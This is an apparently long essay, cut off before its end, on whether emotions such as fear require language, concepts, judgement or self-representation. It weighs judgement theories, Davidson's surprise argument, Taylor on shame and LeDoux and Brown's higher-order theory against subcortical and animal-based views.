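# Does Emotion Require Self-Reflection? Symbolic Thought, Core Affect and the Minds of Animals

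## What the dispute is about: affect, emotion, feeling and self-reflection

Emotions such as fear, anger, joy and disgust belong to a wider class of states that psychologists call affect, which also includes moods, pain and hunger. These states all have valence, meaning they are pleasant or unpleasant, good or bad for the creature in them. There is broad agreement on this, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but not on most other questions about emotion. One long-running disagreement is about which mental abilities a creature needs to have an emotion at all. Some philosophers and scientists hold that it must be able to judge its situation, to classify it, or to represent itself as the one affected. Others hold that emotion, or at least the felt core of it, comes from old brain systems that work without symbols and that humans share with many other animals.

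A rat that catches the scent of a cat and a woman who hears a growl behind her as she walks home both stop dead. Their hearts slow, their muscles tense, and their sight and hearing sharpen. Most people would say that the woman is afraid. She also has things the rat may lack: the word "fear", some idea of what makes a situation dangerous, knowledge about who she is, and the ability to notice the state she is in and describe it later. If fear depends on any of these, the rat may only be doing what frightened people do, but otherwise it is as good a case of fear as she is.

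### The freeze and the brain

Few people dispute the outline of how the freeze comes about, and the debate often refers to the parts of the brain that produce it. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and, in humans, by far its largest part. Its frontal regions, the prefrontal cortex, support attention, planning and working memory, the short-term holding of information in mind. The structures under the cortex are called subcortical. They include the amygdala, an almond-sized cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, and the hypothalamus, which lies at the base of the brain and regulates hormones, heart rate and body temperature. They also include the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. Its top section is the midbrain and its bottom section the medulla. The periaqueductal grey, or PAG, surrounds a narrow fluid-filled canal in the midbrain and coordinates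 defensive, social and pain responses.

According to the review *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat*, signals from the senses reach one part of the amygdala, which detects the threat and passes the signal to another part, the central nucleus. From there it travels to the hypothalamus, the PAG and the medulla. The hypothalamus and medulla widen the pupils, trigger sweating and prepare the heart and muscles for fight or flight. While the threat is still distant, the lower outer part of the PAG slows the heart through the vagus nerve and suppresses movement through the medulla. *Freeze for action* links activity in the upper outer part to fight or flight instead. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs (2026) compares the PAG to the neck of an hourglass, because many kinds of information about danger converge on it and signals spread out from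 it to change breathing, blood pressure, posture and movement together. Most of the detail comes from rodents, but Adolphs thinks the basic scheme holds across vertebrates.

The rat and the woman therefore have much the same circuits for freezing. Theorists who tie emotion to the cortex accept this, but according to the review *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, they deny that activity in these circuits is ever enough by itself for a felt emotion.

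### State, concept and experience

Part of the trouble is that people use "fear" for at least three things, and Adolphs thinks that emotion researchers regularly confuse them.

One is an emotion state, a state of the brain and body that coordinates behaviour, physiology and attention, whether or not the creature feels anything. Adolphs identifies such states by what they do. A fear state can be caused by a tiger, an armed stranger or the mere expectation of either, and it can lead to hiding, running or fighting. It can grow from anxiety into panic, and it persists while the creature assesses the threat. A knee-jerk, by contrast, has one kind of cause and one result, and it either happens or it doesn't. By this test the woman has a fear state, and the rat very probably does too.

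An emotion concept, by contrast, is the ability to classify states or situations as, for example, fear or anger. The woman has one, and Adolphs thinks it unlikely that rats do. Someone can have the concept without the state, as the patient S.M. shows. She had no working amygdala and could explain what fear is, though she seemed not to feel it. Adolphs remarks that a large language model has a concept of fear in just that sense.

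The feeling of fear is the experience of being afraid, which involves what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, for whoever is in it. There is something it is like to choke on smoke, but presumably nothing it is like to be a smoke alarm responding to it. Being awake and responsive is a much weaker condition, which the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, calls creature consciousness. Nobody doubts that the rat is conscious in this weaker sense, but it is an open question whether freezing feels like anything to the rat.

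Having an experience may also differ from being aware that one has it. The philosopher Ned Block holds that phenomenal consciousness can exist without cognitive access, so a creature could have an experience without being able to think about it or report it. To LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, an experience that its owner is unaware of seems barely imaginable and very difficult to test. If Block is right, a rat or a newborn child could feel afraid without being able to notice that it does.

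The division into states, concepts and experiences is also disputed. Adolphs regards the theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, as really a theory of emotion concepts. In the published dialogue *What is An Emotion?* (Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, 2019), he took the theory to concern only conscious feelings. Barrett called this a common misperception, saying that an instance of emotion also includes bodily changes and unconscious inferences. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025) rejects the splitting of emotion into objective physical states and subjective feelings. The division is still useful for finding out what a given writer means by "fear", but that doesn't show that emotion itself divides in the same way.

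### What emotion might require

A typical episode of emotion has many parts. In *Foundations of Emotion*, the philosopher Christine Tappolet (2025) lists how it feels, the bodily changes, the outward expression, the urge to act, the direction of thought, and an evaluation of what the emotion is about. The question of which parts are essential is called the problem of parts, and five answers to it matter here.

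The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that an emotion is an evaluative judgement, so fearing a dog means judging that it threatens oneself. LeDoux and Brown hold that fear is a conscious feeling that arises when a creature represents both a danger and itself as the one in danger. Barrett thinks a brain makes an instance of fear by grouping the present situation with similar past ones under a learned concept. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, traced raw emotional feeling to inherited circuits concentrated below the cortex. Some philosophers, including Jesse Prinz, think that to have an emotion a creature needs only a tracking system, a mechanism whose state varies reliably with how things stand for the organism and which guides its behaviour accordingly.

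These positions require different capacities, which the phrase "emotion requires self-reflection" tends to blur. Language is in one respect the most demanding, since no other animal has it in the human form. In *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015) argue that language helps to constitute emotion because it supports the concepts that emotion needs. But concepts may not need words. Barrett, in the dialogue with Adolphs, is willing to credit even a fly with a concept of a sort, based on physical likeness rather than on anything abstract. A judgement takes more than a concept, because it involves taking something to be true. A woman who has the concept of danger may judge that a growling dog is behind a fence and harmless.

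The two remaining capacities concern the self. A self-schema is stored knowledge of one's identity, past, and usual ways of acting and feeling. Awareness of one's own mental state is narrower, and could in principle exist without much knowledge of one's past. Self-reflection proper means taking oneself or one's own mental state as an object of thought. It contrasts with pre-reflective self-awareness, the implicit sense that an experience is one's own. When my foot hurts, I feel the pain as mine without having to think about myself.

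| Does emotion require... | Language? | Concepts? | Judgement? | A self-schema? | Awareness of one's own state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions are judgements (Solomon, Nussbaum) | Defenders differ | Yes | Yes | No, though the judgement concerns oneself | No |
| Feeling an emotion requires representing oneself (LeDoux and Brown) | Left open | Yes | Yes, as an interpretation of the situation | Yes | Yes |
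| Emotions are built from learned concepts (Barrett) | Defenders differ | Yes | No, unconscious categorising will do | No | Only for knowing which emotion one is in |
| Emotional feelings arise below the cortex (Panksepp) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tracking what matters is enough (Prinz) | No | No | No | No | No |

Only LeDoux and Brown answer yes in both of the columns that concern the self, and their slogan is "no self, no emotion". But even they require less than the word "self-reflection" suggests. They use "introspection" both for deliberately examining a state and for passively noticing it, as one might notice a strawberry on the counter. In their view, a feeling of fear needs only passive noticing. None of the five positions requires a creature to stop and think about its feelings.

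The last two rows differ over what is sufficient, though they look alike. Panksepp's claim is about feeling and particular circuits in mammals. A tracking system might be found in almost any animal, and whether it brings feeling with it is a further question. There is also some agreement that the table doesn't show. Barrett requires concepts for emotions but not for affect itself, so an animal without a concept of fear could still have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

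### Words and facts

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. LeDoux proposes reserving "fear" for the conscious feeling and calling the amygdala's machinery a defensive survival circuit. Michael Fanselow, who also studies defensive behaviour, uses "fear" for the activation of the defensive system, according to the review *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*. The two could agree on everything that happens in a freezing rat's brain and still disagree on whether to call the rat afraid. LeDoux and Brown allow that an animal might in principle be conscious of being in danger, but say this would still not be an emotion, because the animal would not be representing itself as the one in danger. Someone could call that state fear and still agree with them about the animal.

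Both camps think their vocabulary has practical benefits. LeDoux blames the loose use of "fear" for the hope, which has mostly failed, that drugs that make rats less timid would make people feel less afraid. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the opposing worry that requiring consciousness would hold emotion research to a stricter standard than neighbouring fields, since researchers speak of memory in monkeys without first showing that the monkeys consciously remember. These are good reasons for writers to say which sense they mean, but they are not evidence about what goes on in the rat.

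Other questions are factual and would remain however the terms were defined. They include whether activity below the cortex can feel like something without the cortex's help, whether people who have lost much of their self-knowledge still feel sad or afraid, and whether an animal's reaction to a threat leaves behind a lasting negative state. Questions about feeling are the hardest to answer. LeDoux points out that a person can describe a conscious state in words, while an animal or an infant can only behave, and much of the relevant behaviour also occurs without consciousness. LeDoux still thinks it likely that some animals have conscious experiences, and does not conclude that animals or infants feel nothing. But because feelings are hard to study without verbal reports, much of the evidence comes from adult humans, and researchers extend it to rats on the grounds that their brains are similar.

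One disagreement fits neither heading well. In the dialogue of Adolphs and colleagues, Barrett imagines that she and Adolphs see an animal freeze. She infers that it is confused and vigilant, he infers that it is fearful, and she asks who is right. Adolphs thinks there is an answer because evolution has determined the function of the animal's state. Barrett thinks there is no criterion independent of the observers. In her view, categories such as fear are real in the way money is, because people agree to treat certain things as having a certain function. Adolphs replies that astronomers also infer the existence of stars. This is a fair point, since inferring a thing does not make it a convention. But Barrett's case also rests on the claim that the episodes people group together as fear vary so much in body, brain and purpose that only the grouping unites them. Evidence can count for or against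 that claim.

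## The view that emotions are judgements and need concepts

If episodes of fear vary as much in body and behaviour as Barrett believes, they may all count as fear because of what they are about. One person fears a growling dog and stands still, and another fears a fall in the stock market and telephones a broker, but both take something to be a threat. The judgement theory of emotion, also known as cognitivism, starts from this idea. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome held a theory of this kind, and Solomon and Nussbaum are its best-known modern defenders.

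### What fear is about

The modern theory arose in opposition to the psychologist William James, who in 1884 identified emotions with the feeling of changes in one's own body. James argued that nothing would remain of fear without the racing heart, the trembling and the sweat. Scarantino (2010), in *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, explains why cognitivists disagreed. Some emotions seem to involve no noticeable bodily change, since someone can fear that a politician will win an election, and vote accordingly, with a steady pulse. Bodily sensations such as the ache of sore muscles are also not about anything, whereas anger is directed at someone or something. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality.

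The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1963 that each emotion restricts what can be its object. A woman may be afraid of a spider, a letter or a silence, but only if she sees it as threatening harm. Kenny called the spider the material object of her fear. Danger is the formal object, the description that must apply to a thing before anyone can appropriately fear it. The formal object of anger is an offence, that of sadness is a loss, and that of shame is a failure to live up to one's ideal of oneself.

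Seeing the spider as dangerous means evaluating it, and evaluating it seems to mean believing something about it, so fear would contain a belief or judgement. Solomon went further and identified emotions with judgements. In his example, my anger at John for taking my car is my judgement that John has wronged me. Nussbaum also holds that the right judgement is necessary and sufficient for the emotion. Such a theory explains why emotions are about things and why people can criticise them. Fear of a harmless spider can be unreasonable in a way that a toothache cannot, and on this theory the fault lies in a false belief.

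Deigh (1994), in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions*, accepts that emotions have objects and that the concept of each emotion restricts what its objects can be, but denies that emotions must therefore involve beliefs about those objects. A cat can stare only at what is visible, yet it can stare at you without believing that you are visible. A dog can relish only a bone that pleases it, but it need not believe anything about the bone. Deigh thinks Kenny's argument looks better than it is because of the examples that usually go with it, such as pity for a beggar whose misery is a disguise. In these cases the person is mistaken about the object, and a false belief is the natural explanation of the mistake, but it doesn't follow that every emotion with an object involves a belief.

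Fears that persist despite better knowledge are another difficulty. Nussbaum describes Sandra, who was terrified by a dog as a child, has since learned that dogs are no danger to her, and is still afraid of them. Nussbaum's explanation is that Sandra holds two contradictory beliefs, as people often do. This seems hard to accept, because Sandra knows quite well what she believes about dogs and would say her trouble is that she is afraid anyway. Other cognitivists, among them Patricia Greenspan, require only that the frightened person have the thought of danger, whether or not she accepts it. Deigh prefers this to contradictory beliefs, but it still limits fear to creatures that can entertain a proposition, the sort of thing a complete sentence expresses. Perceptual theories of emotion drop that requirement and liken Sandra's fear to a visual illusion that persists after one has measured the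 lines. Her fear also need not come from a false belief to be unreasonable. Deigh says that fear on a cliff edge where one knows oneself to be safe is unreasonable because it persists despite a true belief.

Part of Kenny's argument still holds. In "Primitive Emotions", a chapter in Solomon's edited collection *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), Deigh describes film of the Beatles playing at Shea Stadium in 1965. Thousands of teenage girls scream nonstop, and many of them sob. Anyone who saw only their faces would think they were grieving, but we know they are ecstatic because of what they are weeping at. Deigh uses the example against the theory that facial expressions define the basic emotions, but it also supports the idea that the way an object strikes someone helps to settle which emotion she has. Similarly, when a dog growls at a stranger by the gate, we can make sense of the growl as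 anger because the stranger strikes the dog as an intruder. The argument from objects leaves open whether a creature must judge, or have words, for something to strike it in a certain way.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that it requires both. He did not offer a general theory of emotion in the papers that concern us, but in a 1994 lecture, *The Problem of Objectivity*, he lists fears with beliefs, desires and expectations as states whose content may be true or false, and he denies that a creature can have any such state without understanding that its content may be false. The best-known argument comes from Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) and concerns surprise, which many psychologists count among the basic emotions. Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised, and he asks what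 that involves. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be open to surprise, since something may happen to change its mind.
2. Surprise takes more than losing one belief and acquiring another. The creature must be aware of a contrast between what it did believe and what it now believes.
3. To be aware of that contrast is to believe that the earlier belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief.
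4. A belief about a belief requires the concept of belief, that is, the idea of a state that may be true or false whatever one would like to be the case.
5. Only a creature with language can have that concept.
6. So a creature without language can be neither surprised nor in possession of any beliefs.

Davidson holds that to have beliefs, a person must have the concept of belief and must sometimes apply it to herself. She need not do this for every belief, so she can believe that it is raining without believing that she believes it. On this view, a creature that could never reflect on its beliefs would have none. If fear requires a belief, or anything with the same kind of content, the creature would have no fear either.

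Believers can surely be wrong. But a creature may replace a false belief with a true one without noticing the change, and Davidson himself says that this falls short of surprise. So the fact that beliefs can be corrected does not show that every believer can be surprised in his sense. He adds that no one could have the general stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without some surprises about their correctness. The example of the coin gives little support to this further claim.

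The argument depends most heavily on what surprise requires. Perhaps a mismatch between what a creature expects and what it encounters is enough. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), in *Surprise*, describe the ordinary notion as that of a brief state that unexpected events of all kinds can cause, from sounds and lights to the outcome of an election. When the lights go out in a theatre in the middle of a scene, few people in the audience think about their earlier belief that the lights would stay on. Davidson would say that they are startled, and the two states do differ. But startle is a reaction to something sudden, and there need be nothing sudden about an empty pocket or an empty food bowl. A dog might go to its bowl at the usual hour, find nothing, look behind the bowl, then come back and sniff it again. The dog is not startled, and its behaviour depends on what it expected to find.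 Yet everything it registers may concern the bowl, and nothing in the episode requires it to have a view about its own past opinions. The same may be true of the man with the coin, since if he exclaims "It's gone!" he is talking about the coin.

A mismatch alone is not enough for surprise, however. A thermostat registers the difference between a room's temperature and its setting, and nobody thinks it is surprised. *What Makes Something Surprising?* gives the example of its own abstract, which has exactly 190 words. Readers had no reason to expect that number, yet they don't find it surprising. The paper proposes that an unexpected fact must also be significant to the person who learns it. Morton (2014), in *Surprise*, adds that surprise can be more intellectual or more visceral, so there may be no single standard for it to meet. If significance is what must be added to a mismatch, a missing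 meal has it for a dog. This requirement does not help Davidson, because a fact's being significant to a creature is different from the creature's having a belief about its own beliefs.

Davidson's better reply is that the dog has no expectation to begin with, only a habit. He points out in the 1994 lecture that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken the poison for food. It has done what its make-up causes it to do, and only we see a mistake. In his view, learning doesn't change this, since an animal can learn to avoid a food without any idea that it was wrong about it before. He also considers Donald Weiss's story about Arthur, an alien superdog without language. Arthur heats a strange metal, finds that it won't soften, paces about, sits motionless for a quarter of an hour, and then leaps up to build a much bigger fire. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised then he has reflective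 thoughts, but complains that Weiss's description assumes the point at issue.

What behaviour, short of speech, would convince Davidson that an animal has a concept? Young vervet monkeys give alarm calls for the wrong animals, and adults seem to correct them. Couto (2022), discussing this case, quotes Davidson's remark that training a child or a dog to be clean is like fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow, because neither the animal nor the tub masters a concept as a result. In *Making sense of animals*, by contrast, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons for acting, tied to particular contexts, and that such reasons require the possibility of mistake but not full conceptual abilities. A monkey might then be wrong about eagles by its own standards without having any general notion of error.

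Whichever of them is right, the argument no longer relies on surprise. In the 1994 lecture, Davidson says that surprise cannot explain where we get the concept of truth, because only someone who already has that concept can be surprised. A reader who doubts that belief requires the concept of truth has just as much reason to doubt that surprise does, so the coin example will not persuade her. Couto reports that Davidson later replaced the notion of surprise with the concept of belief. This is roughly right, though in the lecture he still treats awareness of the possibility of surprise as essential to belief.

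Davidson admits he cannot prove the remaining step, from the concept of belief to language, and offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell what direction an object was in, but to tell how far away it was she would need a second bearing from another place. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other can get the idea of an object that exists independently of either of them. The analogy makes it easier to see how language might give us the notion of an objective world, but it doesn't rule out other sources. Davidson says only that he cannot think of any.

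Much also depends on how rich the concept of belief has to be. Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that, on the most plausible consistent readings of the argument, evidence can show one premise or another to be false. Davidson sometimes seems to require a full-blown concept of belief, and at other times only a grasp of the difference between true and false. It is unclear why every believer would need the full-blown concept. As the published commentary *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson* puts it, thinking of oneself as a believer may matter for justifying one's actions but not for having beliefs. It is also unclear why only speakers could have the thinner concept.

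Couto thinks that critics have misread Davidson. She argues that he never denied that animals think, only that anyone could confirm it, because countless sets of beliefs would fit the behaviour of a creature that can't speak. On this reading, saying that a dog believes its owner is home is a useful way to predict what the dog will do, much like saying that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Some passages support her, including Davidson's admission that his reasoning can be challenged at several points. But *Rational Animals* states outright that thinking requires the concept of a thought, and therefore language, which is hard to read as mere doubt. If Couto is right, Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny that the rat is afraid.

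### Shame and putting it into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor makes a more limited and more convincing claim. In *Self-interpreting animals* (online edition 2012), he argues that how human beings understand themselves, including their emotions, is part of what they are. Taylor uses the word "import" for the significance of a situation that gives someone grounds for feeling as she does. Some imports are subject-referring, meaning that one can explain them only by mentioning what matters to a person as a person. Shame is the standard example. Having a certain accent, or being poor, can be shameful only for someone who cares about her standing and dignity and has some idea of what would diminish them. Such emotions also involve what Taylor calls strong evaluation, in which we judge our own desires and motives as worthy or unworthy rather than just weighing how much we want things.

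The claim also concerns language. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* summarises Taylor as saying that we grasp such imports by articulating them, and that doing so may change how we understand ourselves and how we feel. For example, a man might come away uneasy from dinner with an old friend and put it down to boredom. A week later it occurs to him that he was envious of the friend's success, and now he remembers the evening differently and feels some shame about it. Finding the word "envy" has changed how he feels. But he was uneasy before he found the word, and the word could have been wrong. If articulating an emotion can change it, there was usually something there to change, so Taylor's observation does not show that emotions exist only once someone articulates them.

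Some fears certainly refer to the subject in Taylor's way. Fear of disgrace, or of having wasted one's life, makes no sense without a conception of what one's life should be. Physical danger does not depend on such a conception. A lion threatens an antelope whatever the antelope thinks of itself, and the lion's teeth and speed are enough to explain why. The woman who hears a growl on her way home would calm down if she learned that the dog was behind a fence, but that would be because she had learned something about the dog rather than herself. Finding a better word for her state might change it slightly, say from fear to a sort of thrill, but the freeze, and whatever it felt like, came before the word.

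Deigh draws a similar distinction without relying on Taylor. Resentment always includes the thought that someone has treated one unjustly, and only people who have learned some moral concepts can think that. Fear of falling and anger at an intruder do not require such learning. Experiments are needed to find out when children begin to show shame and embarrassment, but few people would expect these emotions in a creature with no sense of how it appears to others. So concepts, and some representation of oneself, may well be necessary for some emotions, but the judgement theory was meant to cover all of them.

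### Antelopes and babies

Deigh argues in his chapter in Solomon's collection that a theory of emotion must account for two facts, that emotions are directed at things and that humans share some of them with other animals. He thinks judgement theories can account for only the first. Horses flee a burning stable in terror, and a hound delights in finding its quarry. If every emotion contains a thought with the content of a sentence, and such thoughts require language, then neither animal has an emotion, and neither does a baby who cries at the sight of a large dog. The Stoics accepted this conclusion. They held that judgement meant assenting to an appearance, and that assent required reason, which humans acquired at fourteen.

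A cognitivist might reply that the antelope does have the concept of danger, either from birth or from experience, since it notices the lion and runs. Deigh answers that detecting a property is different from having a concept of it. Many people can hear when a note is sharp or flat with no concept of the half steps in a scale. Having a concept means being able to apply it to things in thought and to connect the result with other thoughts. The antelope that runs from a lion would ignore a live grenade, so it responds to certain sights and smells rather than to danger in general. Even humans sometimes feel fear without any thought of danger, as when they look down from a precipice and know that they are safe. Deigh suggests that in such cases they respond to what is scary, which often depends on how a thing looks or sounds, whereas they have to work out that a thing is dangerous. Children respond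 to what is scary first and learn what is dangerous later, as when a parent tells them that the big dog won't hurt them.

Part of this is again a question of words, since by the standard on which Barrett's fly has a concept, the antelope has at least a concept of lions. But the contrast behind the words is real, since a person can come to fear a gas she can't see or smell because someone has told her about it. I am more worried about the notion of the scary. If "scary" just means "apt to frighten", it can't help explain what makes a reaction fear rather than disgust. Deigh needs to list the scary looks and sounds without mentioning fear, and he gives only a few examples, such as the exaggerated features of a frightening mask.

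Some cognitivists exclude animals from their theories. Ronald de Sousa describes animals' reactions as mere responses, and Robert Gordon distinguishes a "flight-arousal syndrome", common to many mammals, from the fear he is analysing. Deigh objects that the antelope's states are plainly directed at things, since bucks are angry at their rivals and does are affectionate towards their young. Excluding these states for lacking intentionality would change the meaning of the word. A cognitivist could also say that the theory is about adult humans, whose experience is so full of beliefs that comparing them with animals is irrelevant. But beliefs may accompany every human emotion without being essential to each. Fear of a plunging stock market makes no sense without beliefs about finance, but fear on a cliff edge makes sense whatever the person believes.

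Solomon and Nussbaum want their theories to cover animals, so they use a less demanding notion of judgement. Solomon thinks it uncontroversial that animals judge whether something is worth eating, chasing or courting, though they do not put these judgements into words or reflect on them. Nussbaum loosens the Stoic idea of assent. In her sense, an animal or a small child makes a judgement when it accepts the way the world seems as the way it is, even if it cannot withhold acceptance. She adds that her theory does not imply elaborate calculation or even reflexive self-awareness.

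Deigh regards Nussbaum's as the best attempt at an account of thoughts that are not propositions, but he doubts that such an account is available. The antelope's thought can't be the same as ours minus the words, because what remains of a sentence without its words is its meaning, which logicians call a proposition. If the antelope's thought is something else altogether, then judgement theorists explain human and animal emotions by two different things that share only a name. The idea of acceptance also raises a difficulty. For the Stoics, assent was something one added to an appearance and could refuse. A creature that cannot refuse seems to have only the appearance, and it is unclear what calling this "acceptance" adds.

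### Stretching the word "judgement"

Scarantino thinks the problem is general. Critics of cognitivism have a strict notion of judgement in mind, on which a judgement is an exercise of linguistic ability, involves conscious assent, requires the relevant concepts, and moves people to act only together with a desire. Emotions can lack every one of these features, and one counterexample is enough to refute a theory of all emotions. His own counterexample is blindfright, a fear response to a picture that the person is unaware of having seen. Cognitivists usually respond by relaxing the notion of judgement, which Scarantino calls the Elastic Strategy. When critics said that emotions have a bodily feel, Solomon spoke of bodily judgements. When they said that emotions move us to act by themselves, he answered that emotional judgements have a desire built in. Cognitivists also allow that judgements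 can be unconscious, and that Sandra's can flatly contradict what she knows.

Scientists often widen terms, so widening "judgement" is not a fault in itself. Scarantino objects that judgement theorists have no account of judgement apart from their account of emotion, so whatever emotions turn out to be like, judgements will be like that too. Nussbaum comes close to saying this when she writes that if the emotion is absent, the judgement is not fully there. Nothing could then count against the theory. Its defenders may reply that trees and single cells do not judge, so the theory would be false if a tree had an emotion. Scarantino doubts that they would give it up even then. Even if they would, he says, the theory would be true but trivial, as if one defined water as "X", listed a few properties of X and claimed to have explained what water is.

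Giving acceptance a meaning that one can check independently brings back the old counterexamples. One might say, for example, that a creature accepts an appearance if it acts on it. The antelope would then count as accepting an appearance, because it runs. But Sandra may pat the dog with a trembling hand, and by this test she accepts that the dog is safe while still being afraid of it.

Psychologists have mostly avoided the problem by treating the evaluation as a cause or a part of the emotion, not the whole of it. Magda Arnold, who introduced the term "appraisal" into emotion research in 1960, described appraisals as immediate, automatic and unreflective. Richard Lazarus divided them into stages, which establish whether an event bears on one's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, what part of oneself is at stake, and then what one can do about it. Scarantino thinks that cognitivism's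 real insights are about what causes emotions and what they represent. A theory that kept only Arnold's kind of appraisal could easily include the rat, but it would be hard to tell apart from the theories that the judgement theorists set out to oppose, on which a creature needs only to register what is good or bad for it.

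## The view that feeling an emotion requires representing oneself

LeDoux and Brown accept that the brain evaluates things automatically and without reflection, but they deny that such an evaluation is fear. Inherited circuits, which LeDoux calls survival circuits, make these evaluations by detecting threats and opportunities, and they organise the body's response. In LeDoux and Brown's view, the feeling of fear comes from the same network in the frontal and parietal cortex that makes a person conscious of anything, so their theory of emotion depends on a theory of consciousness.

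### First-order and higher-order theories

A driver deep in conversation stops at a red light, and a minute later she does not remember doing so. Her brain must have registered the light, since she braked, but it is less clear that she consciously saw it. On a first-order theory of consciousness, such as Block's, she may well have, because the processing in her visual cortex is enough for her to experience the light. Attention and working memory only allow her to notice the experience and report it. On a higher-order theory, which the philosopher David Rosenthal has done much to develop, she consciously saw the light only if she was also aware in some way of seeing it. This awareness requires a second mental state that represents the first, known as a higher-order representation, and without it she reacted to the light but did not experience it.

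Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, present the main premise of the higher-order theory as common sense. The premise is that if a creature is in no way aware of being in a certain state, there is nothing it is like for the creature to be in it. First-order theorists like Block deny this, so the premise can't settle their dispute with higher-order theorists. The higher-order state need not itself be conscious, so the theory avoids an endless series of states, each made conscious by another. A driver who consciously sees the road would need a further representation only if she turned her attention to her own seeing.

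LeDoux and Brown also rely on brain imaging. Prefrontal and parietal areas are more active when people report seeing a picture than when a mask, a second image shown straight afterwards, prevents them from seeing it. This evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2017. LeDoux has since co-written a paper in *Neuron* which argues, according to the Institute for Basic Science's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* (2026), that masking often reduces the brain's overall processing of a picture as well as the experience of it. The extra activity may therefore reflect fuller processing rather than consciousness. The *Neuron* paper treats cases such as blindsight, where people respond to things they say they cannot see, as more reliable evidence.

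### A representation of a representation

On Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order state makes a lower state conscious by representing it, so an experience with no lower state to represent would be awkward for the theory. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost much of their sight and have vivid visual hallucinations. In a rare form, the hallucinations are rich even though the visual cortex itself is badly damaged. Brown concludes that an experience consists in having the right kind of higher-order representation, whether or not the senses supply anything for it to represent. But LeDoux and Brown say only that these patients presumably have few or no first-order visual representations, and a first-order theorist could reply that a few are enough.

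They call their version HOROR, for "higher-order representation of a representation". Working memory first combines a sensory state with stored knowledge in a higher-order representation that is not conscious. A further state represents this combination, and to be in that further state is to have the experience. The theory includes the nonconscious representation because experience depends on memory. As LeDoux points out, visual input does not mean "apple" to someone with no knowledge of apples.

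For LeDoux and Brown, experiences that involve the self need a middle layer that includes the person's self-schema, her stored knowledge about herself. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished noetic consciousness, which is awareness of facts, from autonoetic consciousness, which is awareness of an event as happening to oneself, a self that persists in time. He linked noetic consciousness to semantic memory, our store of general knowledge, and autonoetic consciousness to episodic memory, our memory of particular events. The psychologist Stanley Klein separates the two further. A person might know that it rained at a garden wedding she attended in June, and who was there, yet hold this as she would any other fact, without the sense that it happened to her. In LeDoux and Brown's account, that sense arises when the middle layer includes her self-schema.

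### The snake

LeDoux and Brown illustrate the theory with a snake at someone's feet. If the woman walking home meets one, two sets of circuits begin to work in parallel.

Light from the snake reaches her retinas, and her visual cortex builds up a representation of the snake in stages, but she is not yet conscious of it. Signals also reach the amygdala from the thalamus, a sensory relay beneath the cortex, possibly before the cortex has finished. The survival circuit stops her mid-step and prepares her body for danger. According to LeDoux and Brown, she does not yet feel any of this either.

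The visual representation passes to memory systems on the inner side of the temporal lobe, which add what she knows about snakes, including that some bite. Working memory then holds the visual representation together with these facts, still unconsciously. When the cortical network represents that combination, she becomes aware that there is a snake and that the situation is dangerous. LeDoux and Brown do not call this fear, because her awareness does not include herself.

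Her self-schema then enters working memory, and she becomes aware that she is the one standing next to the snake. Even this is not enough for an emotion, since she could be aware of herself in the same way while looking at a pencil. The difference comes partly from the survival circuit. The amygdala triggers the release of chemicals that raise arousal across the brain, including in the cortical network. Changes in her heart and muscles send signals back to the brain, and direct connections from the amygdala to the sensory cortex help keep her attention on the snake. All of this changes the information available to working memory.

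The rest comes from her fear schema, the knowledge stored in memory about harmful things, what people do when they meet them, and how she has coped before. She notices that she has frozen and that her heart is pounding. These facts fit the schema well enough to activate all of it, a process LeDoux and Brown call pattern completion, and she feels fear. Children learn such schemas gradually, and with experience they come to tell fright from startle, panic and dread.

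On this account, the snake causes both the woman's freezing and her fear, by different routes. LeDoux thinks we mistake the fear for the cause of the freezing only because the two usually occur together.

The theory predicts that damage to subcortical circuits should mute fear without abolishing it, because these circuits supply ingredients of the feeling but not the feeling itself. LeDoux and Brown think that studies of people with amygdala damage bear this out, though they admit that nobody knows whether the fear that remains differs in kind or only in strength. This supports their theory less than it may appear to, because someone who places the source of feeling lower down, in the brainstem, would also expect people without an amygdala to go on having feelings. Damage to the brainstem would be a better test, but it often leaves people unconscious and so unable to report what they feel.

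A better argument for the theory is the variety of things people fear. A stranded climber may be afraid of dying of thirst or cold, although the signals of thirst and cold come from circuits that regulate fluids and temperature. People also fear losing their jobs, and some fear that life is meaningless, a fear that may involve no survival circuit. LeDoux and Brown can count all of these as fear because in each case the person interprets her situation as one that may harm her. Someone who identifies fear with one inherited circuit has to say that some of these states are not fear, or that they derive from it. But the argument shows at most that human fear often depends on interpretation. A snake might frighten someone more directly than the thought of unemployment does.

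### "No self, no emotion"

LeDoux and Brown argue that an event causes an emotion in you only if it affects you. On their account, you suffer when your child suffers because your child is, in a sense, part of you, and the suffering of strangers moves you only when you put yourself in their place. They conclude that a higher-order representation of the self is essential to emotion.

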